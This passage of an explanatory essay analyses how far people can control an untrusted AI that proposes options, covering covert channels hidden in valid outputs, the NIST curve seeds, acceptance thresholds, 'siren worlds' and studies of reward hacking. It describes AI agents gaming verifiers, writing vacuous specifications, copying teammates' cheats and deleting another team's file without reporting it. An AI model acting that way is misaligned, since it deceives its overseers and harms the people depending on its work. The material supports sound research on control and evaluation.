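The converse fails in the company's case because its baseline is uniform. If the untrusted system writes the list of 100 schedules itself, it can put any schedule on the list and then select it. Its selection power is the full 19.9 bits, although its final message is only 6.6 bits long. The length of a message limits an untrusted system's selection power only when someone else has decided what the messages mean.

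The equivalence isn't enough reason to give up on quantilizers, even though researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory. A short answer to a person can have large effects because the person fills in the rest, whereas a quantilizer's bits are measured relative to a distribution over complete plans. But quantilizers share a weakness with every limit on output, because the bits accumulate over repeated choices. Twelve monthly choices at 6.6 bits each come to about 80 bits a year.

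### Hidden messages in valid answers

The freedom that lets a generator steer an outcome also lets it send a message. The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem in 1983 with a story about two prisoners planning an escape. The warden carries letters between their cells on condition that he can read them. The prisoners write harmless letters and attach to each a code that proves it is genuine. If several codes would be valid for the same letter, the sender can pass on a secret through the choice of code, and the warden sees nothing wrong. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

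A sender choosing one of n valid outputs can convey at most log₂(n) bits. A generator that submits one of a million valid schedules can send 19.9 bits, enough to spell any four-letter word. If it submits 50 and the recipient sees the whole list, the limit is about 780 bits, or roughly a hundred characters of text.

A random draw shortens the message but does not remove it. Suppose the recipient, perhaps another AI system that reads the crews' rota, sees only the schedule the company carries out. The generator can divide the million schedules into 20,000 groups of 50, give each group a meaning, and submit one whole group. The recipient can then tell which group was submitted from whichever schedule the lottery picks. This conveys log₂(20,000), or 14.3 bits, which is exactly the generator's selection power. With a quota of 50,000 schedules, there are only 20 groups and 4.3 bits. In general,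 the final choice cannot carry more information on average than the selection power, because that information is an average of log ratios, none of which can exceed the selection power.

A hidden message can do damage even when every schedule is harmless, so a specification that excludes all harmful schedules does not stop the generator from sending one. One remedy is to allow only one valid output, such as the cheapest schedule, with ties settled alphabetically, so that the message has zero bits. But this rule brings back the hard optimization that mild selection avoids. If the cheapest schedule services both of the hospital's lines in one trip, the company will cut the hospital's power every time. Consensus sampling instead limits how much information can leak.

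### Curves that passed every check

Cryptographers have had to deal with an untrusted supplier of options in practice. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves for encryption and digital signatures. Five of them have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b

where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime p. For the curve P-256, the prime is 256 bits long. Computers can quickly add a point on the curve to itself a given number of times, but nobody knows a practical way to recover that number from the result, and the encryption depends on this. As Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, nearly every value of b should give a secure curve, as far as anyone knows, but someone could in principle engineer a b that weakens it.

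The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, supplied the curves. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recount in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that an NSA representative on a standards committee offered to provide them because counting the points on a random curve, a necessary safety test, was still very difficult in 1997. To guard against a rigged choice, the standard required the supplier to start from a seed, a string of 160 bits, and pass it through the hash function SHA-1 to obtain b. The supplier could not choose a weak curve first and then find a seed that produced it, and anyone could repeat the calculation from the published seed.

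The NSA was thus the generator, and the public tests were the verifier. There was no selector, since NIST's list had one such curve for each size of prime. Every curve passed the tests, but Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) notes that the NSA did not explain the seeds.

The curves came up in an online newsgroup in June 1999. Johnson (1999), in *NIST annouces set of Elliptic Curves*, suggested that the random curves should ease some fears. Johnson argued that anyone who wanted to plant a weak curve would have trouble finding a very rare weakness by trying seeds, and that somebody else would probably discover a common one. Michael Scott replied that one curve in a million might have a flaw that only the NSA knew about, and the agency could then try about a million seeds to find a flawed curve. In the N/m bound, N is a million and m is 1, which is 20 bits of selection power.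 Scott thought that the NSA might have enough computing power to try a billion seeds.

The public check could not settle this, because it shows only that b came out of SHA-1, not that the seed was random. *Rigidity*, a page on the curve-assessment site SafeCurves, makes this point and classes the NIST curves as "manipulatable", since a supplier can search through seeds. It reserves "trivially manipulatable" for procedures where the supplier can work backwards from a chosen curve, as with a French government curve that came with no explanation.

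Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) tried both kinds of manipulation in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a mock manual for an attacker. They had no real weakness to plant, so they used a visible pattern in b as a stand-in. Without a hash, they started from a b of their own design and stepped upwards until the curve passed the public tests, which took 78 minutes on a single processor core. With a hash routine they had designed for speed, they searched for a b beginning with the characters BADA55EC, which occurs about once in 4.3 billion curves. A cluster of 41 graphics processors found a 256-bit example within 7 hours. So a hash limits the supplier to trial and error, but a well-equipped supplier can run a great many trials.

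Scott's remedy was to take b from the digits of π, which everyone would accept as innocent. Someone still has to choose the constant, the hash function and the way to turn digits into a curve, so this removes less freedom than it seems to. In a fuller version of the manual, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) found that plausible variations on the procedure of Brainpool, a German consortium that used such constants, yield millions of curves. That gives the supplier at least 20 bits of selection power, enough to find a curve with a one-in-a-million weakness. The SafeCurves criteria favor "rigid" procedures, in which the supplier explains every choice and can vary almost nothing.

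Press reports on Edward Snowden's leaked documents revealed in 2013 that the NSA did plant a back door in another standard, a random number generator called Dual EC. Dual EC used two fixed points, P and Q, and anyone who knew the number k for which Q equals k times P could defeat it. Koblitz and Menezes note that the standard did not explain the source of the points, so the NSA could have picked P and k first and then calculated Q. This would have constructed the back door with one multiplication instead of a search.

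They nevertheless thought a back door in the curves highly implausible. If the NSA could break one in 2^40 of the curves that everyone else considered safe, it would have had to try about 2^48 seeds, because about one curve in 2^8 passes the public tests. The weak class would also contain about 2^209 curves, and outside researchers would have had to miss it since 1997.

In 2017 Bernstein and Lange told Koblitz and Menezes of a more efficient search. Known maps between curves can carry a weakness from one curve to another with the same number of points, so a fairly small weak class can compromise many curves outside it. An agency that knew of 2^61 suitable weak curves could have expected to find a match after trying about 2^70 curves. The N/m bound still holds for this search, but the baseline risk is far higher than the size of the weak class suggests. Koblitz and Menezes accepted that they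 had overstated the difficulty, but replied that the search would have needed at least 2^86 bit operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997.

### Where the seeds came from

Bernstein had asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds in 2014. According to Cook, Solinas replied that they were hashes of a humorous English message, but that he could no longer remember the message or the exact procedure. Anthropic quotes Solinas's guess that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer. The seeds' origin mattered because, as Valsorda pointed out at the time, the certificates that secure much of the web use P-256 and P-384.

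In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude, without mentioning the passphrase story. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary Unix random number generator, which the NSA's program had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a new version of the program that produced the published seeds. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd seed gave the curve.

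The program finds roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and P-256 came from the second valid seed after its start time. Valsorda found no good reason for these gaps but thinks a bug is one possible cause.

Valsorda estimates the supplier's freedom generously, assuming that the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 as a start time, and then any of the first 16 acceptable curves. That gives about a billion choices, or just under 30 bits. The search that Bernstein and Lange described needed 70 bits, so the discovery rules it out. Even if the NSA had tried every choice, a weakness that affects one in 2^40 acceptable curves would have had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting into P-256.

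If the NSA had picked its start times on purpose, thirty bits of selection would still be enough to find a curve with Scott's one-in-a-million weakness. Ruling that out depends on the older argument that a weakness that common would affect about 2^229 curves of 256 bits, and cryptographers would have had to miss it in all of them for nearly thirty years. Before October 2026, nobody outside the NSA could put a figure on the agency's freedom to choose among seeds. The seeds are 160 bits long, and without the program that produced them, outsiders could only estimate how many the NSA might have tried by guessing its computing power.

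## Acceptance thresholds when the proposer has aims of its own

Instead of holding a lottery, the electricity company could announce that it will adopt the first schedule that passes the verifier and costs less than a stated sum. This avoids the hard search for the best schedule, but a generator that knows the threshold can aim for it. Economists have long studied this situation as a game in which one party proposes and the other can only accept or refuse. How well a threshold protects the approver depends on what the proposer can offer and what happens if the approver refuses.

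### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local referendums on public spending. A committee proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal assume the committee, which they call the agenda setter, wants the largest budget it can get, like a school superintendent who sincerely believes in the value of schools.

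In a simple version, there is one approver and every outcome is a point on a line. The outcome is 0 if the approver rejects the proposal. The approver's ideal is 5, the proposer's is 12, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. The approver likes 10 exactly as much as 0, since both are 5 away, and so accepts anything from 0 to 10. The proposer offers 10 and the approver accepts, which leaves the approver no better off than with no proposal, despite having a veto and using it sensibly.

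An approver with an ideal of 5 and a fallback of s, somewhere below 5, accepts anything up to 10 − s. Raising the fallback from 0 to 3 therefore lowers the outcome from 10 to 7. Romer and Rosenthal prove a general version for majority votes. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's preferred budget, lowering it never leads to a smaller approved budget. They conclude that most voters may be better off if the committee can raise some tax without asking them, because voters will approve almost any budget if the fallback is no schools at all. They suggest testing this in Oregon, where the fallback varied widely between school districts. Each district could levy a sum without a vote, and that sum grew by 6 per cent a year from a base tied to the district's spending in 1916.

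When an untrusted AI supplies the options, the fallback is whatever happens if people reject all of them. A company that can reuse last year's maintenance schedule can reject a mediocre new one. If its lines will fail without maintenance and nobody remembers how to plan it by hand, a schedule only has to be better than no maintenance, which is a very low threshold. Keeping a workable fallback is a cheap protection, but it helps only against faults the company can see.

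The approver could also do better by promising in advance to accept only outcomes from 4 to 6. The proposer would then offer 6. But if the proposer offers 9 anyway, refusing leaves the approver with 0, which is worse, so the promise is hard to keep. A mechanical selector that applies a published rule solves this problem, because nobody decides afterwards whether to make an exception.

The proposer's uncertainty can also help the approver. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) analyses a proposer who does not know which proposals the approver would veto. The proposer may then do best by offering a menu, from which the approver can often choose exactly what they want. A menu can be best, for example, when the approver's ideal is more likely to lie near the fallback than near the proposer's ideal. A generator that has read the specification, or that can submit options until one passes, faces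 much less of this uncertainty.

### Delegated search

In the referendum model, the proposer can offer any point on the line. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies how much the approver loses by leaving the search to a proposer who has to find options before offering them. The paper calls the approver the principal and the proposer the agent.

The agent draws n options independently at random from a distribution that the principal knows. Each option has a value x to the principal and a value y to the agent, and the two may be unrelated or opposed. The agent proposes one option, and the principal sees its value x but never sees the other options. The principal cannot pay the agent to propose something better, and can only announce in advance which proposals are acceptable. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that more elaborate arrangements, such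 as asking the agent for several proposals, do no better than a rule that accepts or rejects a single one.

They compare the result with x*, the value of the best of the same n options, which the principal would have chosen after searching alone. Their theorem has three parts:

- Whatever the agent wants, some threshold on x gives the principal at least half of the average value of x*.
- If x and y are independent and vary continuously, a suitable threshold gives at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.
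- If the principal can also see y, and demands a higher x from options that the agent likes more, the share rises to nearly 74.5 per cent when n is large.

They also show that none of these shares can be improved without further assumptions.

The proof uses a prophet inequality, a result about gambling. A gambler sees n random prizes one at a time and may take one, but cannot return to a prize after passing it up. A prophet who knows all the prizes in advance takes the largest. A gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold still wins, on average, at least half as much as the prophet. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegation has the same structure. If the options are ordered from the agent's favorite to its least favorite, the agent proposes the first one that meets the threshold. The gambler's guarantee holds for any order of prizes, so it holds for any preferences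 the agent has.

The argument for one half is short. Set the threshold θ so that the best of the n options reaches it half the time. The best option is worth at most θ plus the amounts by which all the options exceed θ, added together:

average of x* ≤ θ + sum of the average excesses.

The principal receives at least half of each term on average. Half the time some option reaches the threshold and the principal receives at least θ, which contributes θ/2. For any single option, the probability that none of the others reaches the threshold is at least one half. If only that option reaches it, the agent has nothing else acceptable to offer, so the principal receives the option's whole excess over θ. The principal therefore also gets, on average, at least half of every option's excess.

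No general guarantee can exceed half of what the principal would get on average by searching alone. Suppose the agent examines 100 options, where nearly all options are worth 1 to the principal and one in 100,000 is worth 1,000. The agent prefers the ordinary ones. Searching alone would yield the principal about 2 on average, with 1 of that coming from the rare options. A principal who accepts ordinary options gets about 1, because the agent always has one to offer. Holding out for a rare option also yields about 1 on average, since the agent finds one in only about one search in a thousand.

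### Two options and a hostile agent

In a simple example, the agent draws two options, each with a value to the principal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and always proposes the worse of the acceptable ones. Without a threshold, the principal gets the worse option, which is worth 1/3 on average, while the better one averages 2/3.

With a threshold t, both options are acceptable with probability (1 − t)², and the worse of them then averages t + (1 − t)/3. Exactly one is acceptable with probability 2t(1 − t), and it averages (1 + t)/2. Adding these up gives

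average value = (1 + 3t − 3t² − t³)/3,

which is highest at t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

| Threshold | Chance that neither option qualifies | Average value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.49 |
| 0.41 | 17% | 0.55 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.18 |

The best threshold recovers 83 per cent of what the principal could have got alone, even though the agent is as unhelpful as the rules allow. The threshold in the proof, 0.71, is a poor choice here but still recovers 63 per cent. If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's, the best threshold is 1/3 and the average rises to 0.59.

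Suppose the principal sets the threshold at 0.41, expecting the agent to examine two options, but the agent examines a thousand. Hundreds will be acceptable, and the worst of those is worth about 0.415. The extra search has made the principal worse off, although a principal who knew about it could have demanded 0.99 and almost always got it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent has searched matters more than knowing how much the agent gains.

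### An AI generator in the agent's place

The theorem is encouraging because it holds even when the agent and the principal have completely opposed interests over which option to choose, but several of its other assumptions fit an untrusted AI badly.

The guarantee assumes that the principal sees the true value of the proposed option. If the company sees only a score, the guarantee applies only to the score. For example, a limit on cost would not rule out a cheap schedule that cuts off the hospital, though an agent that really draws its 50 options at random will rarely find one.

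The agent also finds its options rather than designing them. The proof depends on this, because the principal's gains above θ come from cases where the only acceptable option happens to be a good one. A generator that can construct a schedule worth exactly θ never has to offer a better one.

The loss can then be far greater than half. Suppose the generator can build a plan of any value up to some limit, and always submits the least valuable plan that the company will accept. The company doesn't know the limit, but thinks it is at least x with probability 1/x, for every x from 1 to a million. A threshold of 100 then earns 100 one time in a hundred, for an average of 1, and every other threshold in that range has the same average. A loyal generator would deliver the limit, which averages 1 + ln(1,000,000), or about 14.8. The best threshold therefore gives the company about 7 per cent of what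 a loyal generator would, and a wider range of possible limits would make the share smaller. If the company knew the limit, it could set the threshold there and lose nothing.

The original model has the same problem. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025) note in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, an annotated reading list, that with a single agent no rule can guarantee any fixed share of x* unless the principal knows something about the distribution of values. People often turn to a powerful AI because they do not know how good the solutions in a field could be.

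In the model, the agent values any accepted option at least as much as no option. This excludes a saboteur who withholds proposals, and no threshold helps against one.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's other model suits an untrusted generator better. The principal and the agent both know the full list of options and what each is worth, but not which ones are feasible. The agent bears the cost of finding out. The principal scores each option by its value minus the ratio of its investigation cost to its chance of being feasible, so an option worth 10 that costs 2 to investigate and has a 50% chance of being feasible scores 10 − 2/0.5 = 6. A threshold on this score secures at least half of what the principal could have gained by investigating alone, net of investigation costs. The generator cannot invent options, because people wrote the list, but the model requires people to know the value of everything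 on it, including its hidden harms.

### Siren worlds

In delegated search, a higher threshold may leave the principal with no option, but any option that meets it will be better. Stuart Armstrong's argument about "siren worlds" challenges the idea that a higher threshold yields better options when those options are too complicated to judge fully.

Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. People confine it to designing possible future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about, and they inspect every design before approving it. The AI is honest except in choosing which worlds to present. A whole future holds far more detail than any inspection can cover, so the AI can design a "siren world" that satisfies every test and contains as much misery as possible wherever the tests don't reach.

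Siren worlds are possible even if nobody designs them, so an exhaustive search for the world that looks best on inspection could find one without an evil AI. Such a search would also favour what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which hide nothing sinister but are optimised to look good. A truly good world would seldom rank first, because its people would put their effort into things other than looking good.

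Raising the acceptance threshold can backfire. Suppose that one ordinary plan in ten scores at least 1, one in a hundred scores at least 2, and so on, while one plan in a million is deceptive and meets any threshold.

| Score required | Ordinary plans that reach it | Share of passing plans that are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

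Armstrong recommends choosing at random among acceptable worlds, or searching only a limited number, rather than seeking the best one. For instance, 25 yes-or-no decisions give people about 33 million futures to choose from, probably too few to include a marketing world. Armstrong's crucial condition is that none of those decisions switches on an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

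Critics replied that the argument shows only that the best-looking world is probably not the best one, not that it is worse than a world that barely passes. If the inspection is people's best estimate of quality, a higher score should still mean a better world on average. These critics would reject the assumption in the model above that deceptive plans reach high scores so easily. If raising the bar removed the same fraction of deceptive plans as ordinary ones, the deceptive share of passing plans would not change.

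Defenders of the argument answered that effort spent on seeming good takes away from effort spent on being good. Near the top, making a world better gets harder, while exploiting a human bias takes about as much effort as before, so further gains in score come increasingly from the bias. The critics are right that a gap between score and quality is not enough alone. The argument also requires deception to be the easier way to raise the score, and for plans that nobody designed to deceive, this could vary by subject.

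Critics also questioned the advice to search less. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren world. Armstrong would examine perhaps 10^102 worlds and take the best-looking one, with about a 10^−18 chance of picking a siren. Stopping at the first world that passes lowers that chance to 10^−20, however long the search takes. Armstrong accepted that this rule, which is plain threshold selection, was better.

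This advice relies on options arriving at random. Lowering the bar from 9 to 3 makes deceptive plans rarer among all plans that pass, but not among the plans an untrusted generator sends.

Another defence is to score each plan under several hypotheses about what people value. Averaging the scores is not enough. Suppose a plan scores 100 under a hypothesis with weight 0.9 and 0 under one with weight 0.1. Its average is 90, which beats a plan that scores 80 under both. Multiplying the scores, with the weights as exponents, gives the first plan 0 and the second 80, so a very low score under one hypothesis can rule out a plan. This protects people only from harms that at least one hypothesis covers, and a set of world models has the same limit.

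### When checking is costly or options expire

Later work on delegated choice drops some of the assumptions that fit AI badly. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent lie about what a proposal is worth, while the principal can pay to find out. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 plans is any good, it is worth 100, and each inspection costs 1. A principal searching alone would need about 500 inspections, which would cost far more than the plan is worth. An agent can name the plan, and the principal can confirm it with one inspection. But if an inspection costs more than any plan is worth, the principal does better by picking a plan without inspecting any.

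Neither delegation nor independent inspection is reliably good, so Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare their expected values in advance and use whichever is higher. When consulting the agent is free, this guarantees at least a third of what the best possible rule could achieve, or half if every inspection costs the same. That benchmark is weaker than x*, and no rule can guarantee a fixed share of x* once inspection costs money. The model also assumes that an inspection reveals the true value, but Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters describes cases in which it would not.

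Some principals cannot evaluate proposals and can only ban options beforehand, based on what they know about them in general. Someone who writes a specification and then accepts whatever passes is in a similar position. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that no such rule can guarantee a fixed share of x*, and that finding the best list of bans is computationally intractable in general, although a simple method achieves a third of what the best list would achieve. In other work they cite, the principal can choose a whole set of options at once, or learn the distribution of values by dealing repeatedly with the same agent. Such learning assumes that the future resembles the past, which is doubtful if developers keep replacing the generator with more capable versions.

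*Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent who sees n options one at a time and must propose each one or let it go for good. In the worst case, the principal's guaranteed share falls from one half to the order of 1/n, because the agent keeps waiting for an option it prefers.

Their example has two rounds. The first option is worth 3 to the agent. To the principal it is worth 8 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The second option is always worth 4 to the principal. To the agent it is worth 16 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise. A principal searching alone averages 5, by taking the first option if it is worth 8 and the second if not. If the principal would accept a second option worth 16 to the agent, the agent always waits for the second round, and the principal gets at most 4. The best rule averages 4.25. It refuses a second option worth 16 to the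 agent, even though the principal values it the same as one worth 2 to the agent, because refusing it removes the agent's reason to wait.

The loss is smaller when the agent's payoffs do not vary much, or when the two parties' values for each option are never far apart. Letting the agent see k options ahead, or propose k of them, improves the worst case only to the order of k/n.

### Limiting what the AI knows

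A principal can also restrict the information the agent uses to choose. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) analyse a designer who delegates decisions to an AI but cannot tell whether it is fully aligned or trying to do as much damage as possible.

The running example is a medical treatment. Treating a person counts as +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving them untreated counts as 0. In one group, the treatment would help 4/9 of the people, but the designer does not know which ones. The AI can use further data, such as medical images, to tell them apart. The designer sets the fraction of the group that the AI must treat, which is easy to audit, and limits how far the data may shift the predicted chance of success for any patient.

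With unrestricted data and a treatment rate of 4/9, an aligned AI treats exactly the right people and scores 4/9, while a misaligned AI treats the same number of people, all of whom are harmed, and scores −4/9. Lowering the treatment rate reduces the possible gain and the possible loss equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted data each unit of best-case gain comes with one unit of worst-case loss, so someone who gives more weight to the worst case than to the best case should not use the AI.

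Restricting the data improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose that the data can show that a patient is certain to benefit, but can never lower anyone's predicted chance of benefiting below 1/3, and that the AI must treat 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI scores 1/6. A misaligned AI cannot find a set of patients among whom fewer than a third would benefit, so it scores 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3), or −1/18. The possible gain is three times the possible loss. For a designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8, this arrangement is worth 1/36, compared with −1/9 for the unrestricted one and 0 for treating nobody.

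Where a treatment would usually fail, the best restriction lets the AI see data that identify the people the treatment would help, but limits data that identify those it would harm. Where a treatment usually works, the restriction is reversed. Relying on the AI is also most worthwhile for groups in which the treatment helps close to half the people. As the designer grows more cautious, the designer stops using the AI first for a group with a success rate of 1/10, then for one with 7/10, and last for one with 4/9.

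In an earlier version, *Friend or Foe* (2025), the AI reported how the data relate to success. The 2026 paper shows that the designer does at least as well by fixing the treatment rate and letting the AI choose the patients. Without a fixed rate, a misaligned AI could get the designer to treat everyone who would be harmed, which is 5/9 of the group.

The electricity company could apply the same idea by replacing the names on its network map with random codes. A generator trying to sabotage the hospital's supply could not tell which lines to target and would have to pick blindly. The codes would not stop a generator that looks only for cheap schedules from proposing to service the hospital's two lines in one trip, because that is cheap whatever the lines are called.

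Fudenberg and Liang assume that the designer can set the limits on the data freely, and leave open how to derive them from real records. That is difficult when the AI is good at inference. It could infer that a line whose load never drops at night probably supplies a hospital or something similar, so the company would also have to hide the load figures, which the AI needs to plan safe outages.

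## What AI systems have done when they supply the options

The bounds and models so far describe the worst a generator could do. Experiments on what AI systems have done in that role cover three kinds of behaviour. A system can exploit a faulty check by submitting something that passes but that the check's writers would have wanted to exclude. It can steer within a sound check, where every proposal is acceptable but the choice among them still shifts the result. And it can steer on purpose, because training or instructions have given it an aim that differs from its users'.

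### Searching against an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. An evaluator, a fixed piece of code that the user typically supplies, runs and scores each program, and the high scorers become the material for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying the system to 67 mathematical problems, many of which involve finding an object, such as a graph or a packing, with the highest possible score. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several.

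In the usual mode, each program is a search procedure with a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can start a search through millions of objects, and a run can involve thousands of calls. No lottery or threshold limits the optimisation. If one object in a million exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a few hundred random tests would almost certainly miss the flaw, but a search of this size would probably find it and then build on it, because the flawed object would score well. For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive at only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between them could get the top score.

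Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier is critical to the system's performance. Mathematics has a further safeguard because people can examine the winning object separately from its score. For one problem, another Google system, Deep Think, proved that AlphaEvolve's construction was correct. A third system, AlphaProof, formalised the proof so that the proof checker Lean could confirm it. The electricity company has no such safeguard, because no theorem would establish that a schedule is harmless.

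### Verified programs that promise very little

Software verification resembles the case where a trusted checker passes or rejects an AI's work. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, can prove that a program satisfies its postcondition, a formal statement of what must be true when the program finishes. If the AI also writes the postcondition, it can pass the check by writing one so weak that it guarantees almost nothing about the program.

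Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt another group's pipeline, in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and software translates the verified program into Python. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of coding problems, ten times per problem. They counted how many accepted programs had any postcondition, and how many had one that referred to a separate specification.

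| Problem set | Attempts that Dafny accepted | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to the specification | Attempts that passed ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

Dafny still proves some things about a program with no postcondition, such as that it finishes, but not that its answer is right. On LiveCodeBench it accepted 9,731 programs, but only 5,819 attempts passed the tests, so at least 40 per cent of the accepted programs did not pass. These include a small number that failed to compile or run.

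None of this shows that the model was gaming the verifier. The prompt came from the original pipeline and contained an example program without a postcondition, which the model may have copied. Vempaty and colleagues note that their experiment does not separate the effect of the prompt from the model's ability. Their test for a tied postcondition is also imperfect, since it rejects meaningful postconditions that name nothing in the specification. The finding that about nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition doesn't depend on that test.

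They found a clearer failure in an early draft of their own pipeline. One component's postcondition required only a result of zero or more, so Dafny correctly verified a program that always returned zero. About 27 per cent of the components that had passed Dafny in that draft failed the test for a tied postcondition, so the team made the test compulsory.

Even with compulsory ties, some fully verified programs failed hidden tests. In the improved pipeline, which produced Rust programs, 124 of 1,080 failed on one problem set (11.5 per cent) and 229 of 1,545 on another (14.8 per cent). The specifications may have missed part of the task, but bad translations or faulty tests could also be responsible. For the second set, the team turned each postcondition into a small program and checked that it accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 of the 1,316 verified programs that had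 passed the hidden tests also passed this check and a few related ones. Most of the rest presumably had inadequate specifications, since their code and proofs had already passed. Their proofs therefore did not guarantee correct answers, even though the answers were right.

People also write weak specifications for AI systems to satisfy. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tests whether models can produce verified code. The paper reports a manual review of five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and data source. Roughly 9 per cent of the specifications reviewed were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the originals. Where a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, which the paper treats as correct. The review found no cheating beyond what automatic checks had already caught. The models solved the problems as written, as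 a generator looking for cheap schedules would if the request left out the hospital.

Having the AI write the specification is not yet an easy remedy. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, found that the strongest of ten models wrote correct code from a plain description 97.5 per cent of the time, but a correct specification only 57.2 per cent. Its score for proofs was 13.8 per cent in May 2026 and has probably risen since, but better proofs would not fix an incorrect specification.

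### How often agents cheat

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an AI satisfies the checks on a task but violates its intent. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, compares how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

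| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with openly available weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

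The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. With uncertainty this large, the order of neighbouring models may be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be explained that way.

Gray Swan's definition covers tricking a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report. Because the definition includes cases like this, the rates do not show how often a model's proposals would get past a verifier.

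Cheating is hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that the rules prohibit or that goes outside the permitted scope. It did not prompt any model to cheat, and it used another language model to read each full record of reasoning and actions. That model misses some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in computer tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can detect their use. This gives a reliable count, but only of the planted loopholes.

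*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could copy other agents. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

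The copying also matters for a single generator that works in rounds. A loop like AlphaEvolve's shows the generator its earlier successes, so if one exploit passes, the generator could base the next batch on it. Vaid's results suggest that a company running such a loop should hide rejected exploits from the generator as well as remove them from the pool.

### Adversaries who know a sound verifier

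*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what a proposer can do when the check has no gaps. Its tasks include running a household battery hour by hour for a day without breaking the battery's limits, and deciding which power stations to switch on over 48 time steps. A trusted solver can do both, but slowly, so the system is designed to let an AI make as many of the decisions as possible.

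The AI proposes several steps at a time, four in the case of the battery. The verifier simulates them and stops at the first step that would break a constraint. A cost rule then applies to the steps before that point. Let V(s) be the estimated cost of completing the task from state s with the solver in charge, and let τ be a tolerance, such as 0.04. The controller carries out the longest run of steps for which

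cost of the steps + V(state afterwards) ≤ (1 + τ) × V(state before).

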